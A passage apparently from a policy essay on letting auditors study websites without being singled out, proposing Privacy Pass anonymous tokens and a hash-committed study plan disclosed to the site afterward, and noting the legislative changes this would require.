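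The result is safe only if the auditor looks like many other visitors. Anonymous tokens can help. A trusted issuer gives each person or program a limited number of tokens, and the site can check that a token is genuine without learning who received it. The IETF has published a standard for such tokens, called Privacy Pass. If ordinary readers and auditors used the same tokens, a site could limit each visitor's requests without being able to pick out the auditors. The tokens would not help a publisher identify which visits to exclude from its advertising figures.

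Disclosing the visits after the study would deal with that. Before starting, the auditor would write a document listing the study's purpose, dates, network addresses and maximum number of requests, and publish a hash, which is a short code computed from the document's text. The hash reveals nothing useful about the plan, but any later change to the document would produce a different code. Afterward, the auditor would send the document to the site, which could check it against the hash, find the visits in its logs and subtract them from its audience figures.

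Both bills would have to change to allow this, because they require disclosure by the time of the visit. Publishers would also lose the chance to refuse in advance, so they would probably want a low limit on requests in return. Many auditors could accept one, since a study of 500 pages on a newspaper's site would take 83 minutes at one request every ten seconds.
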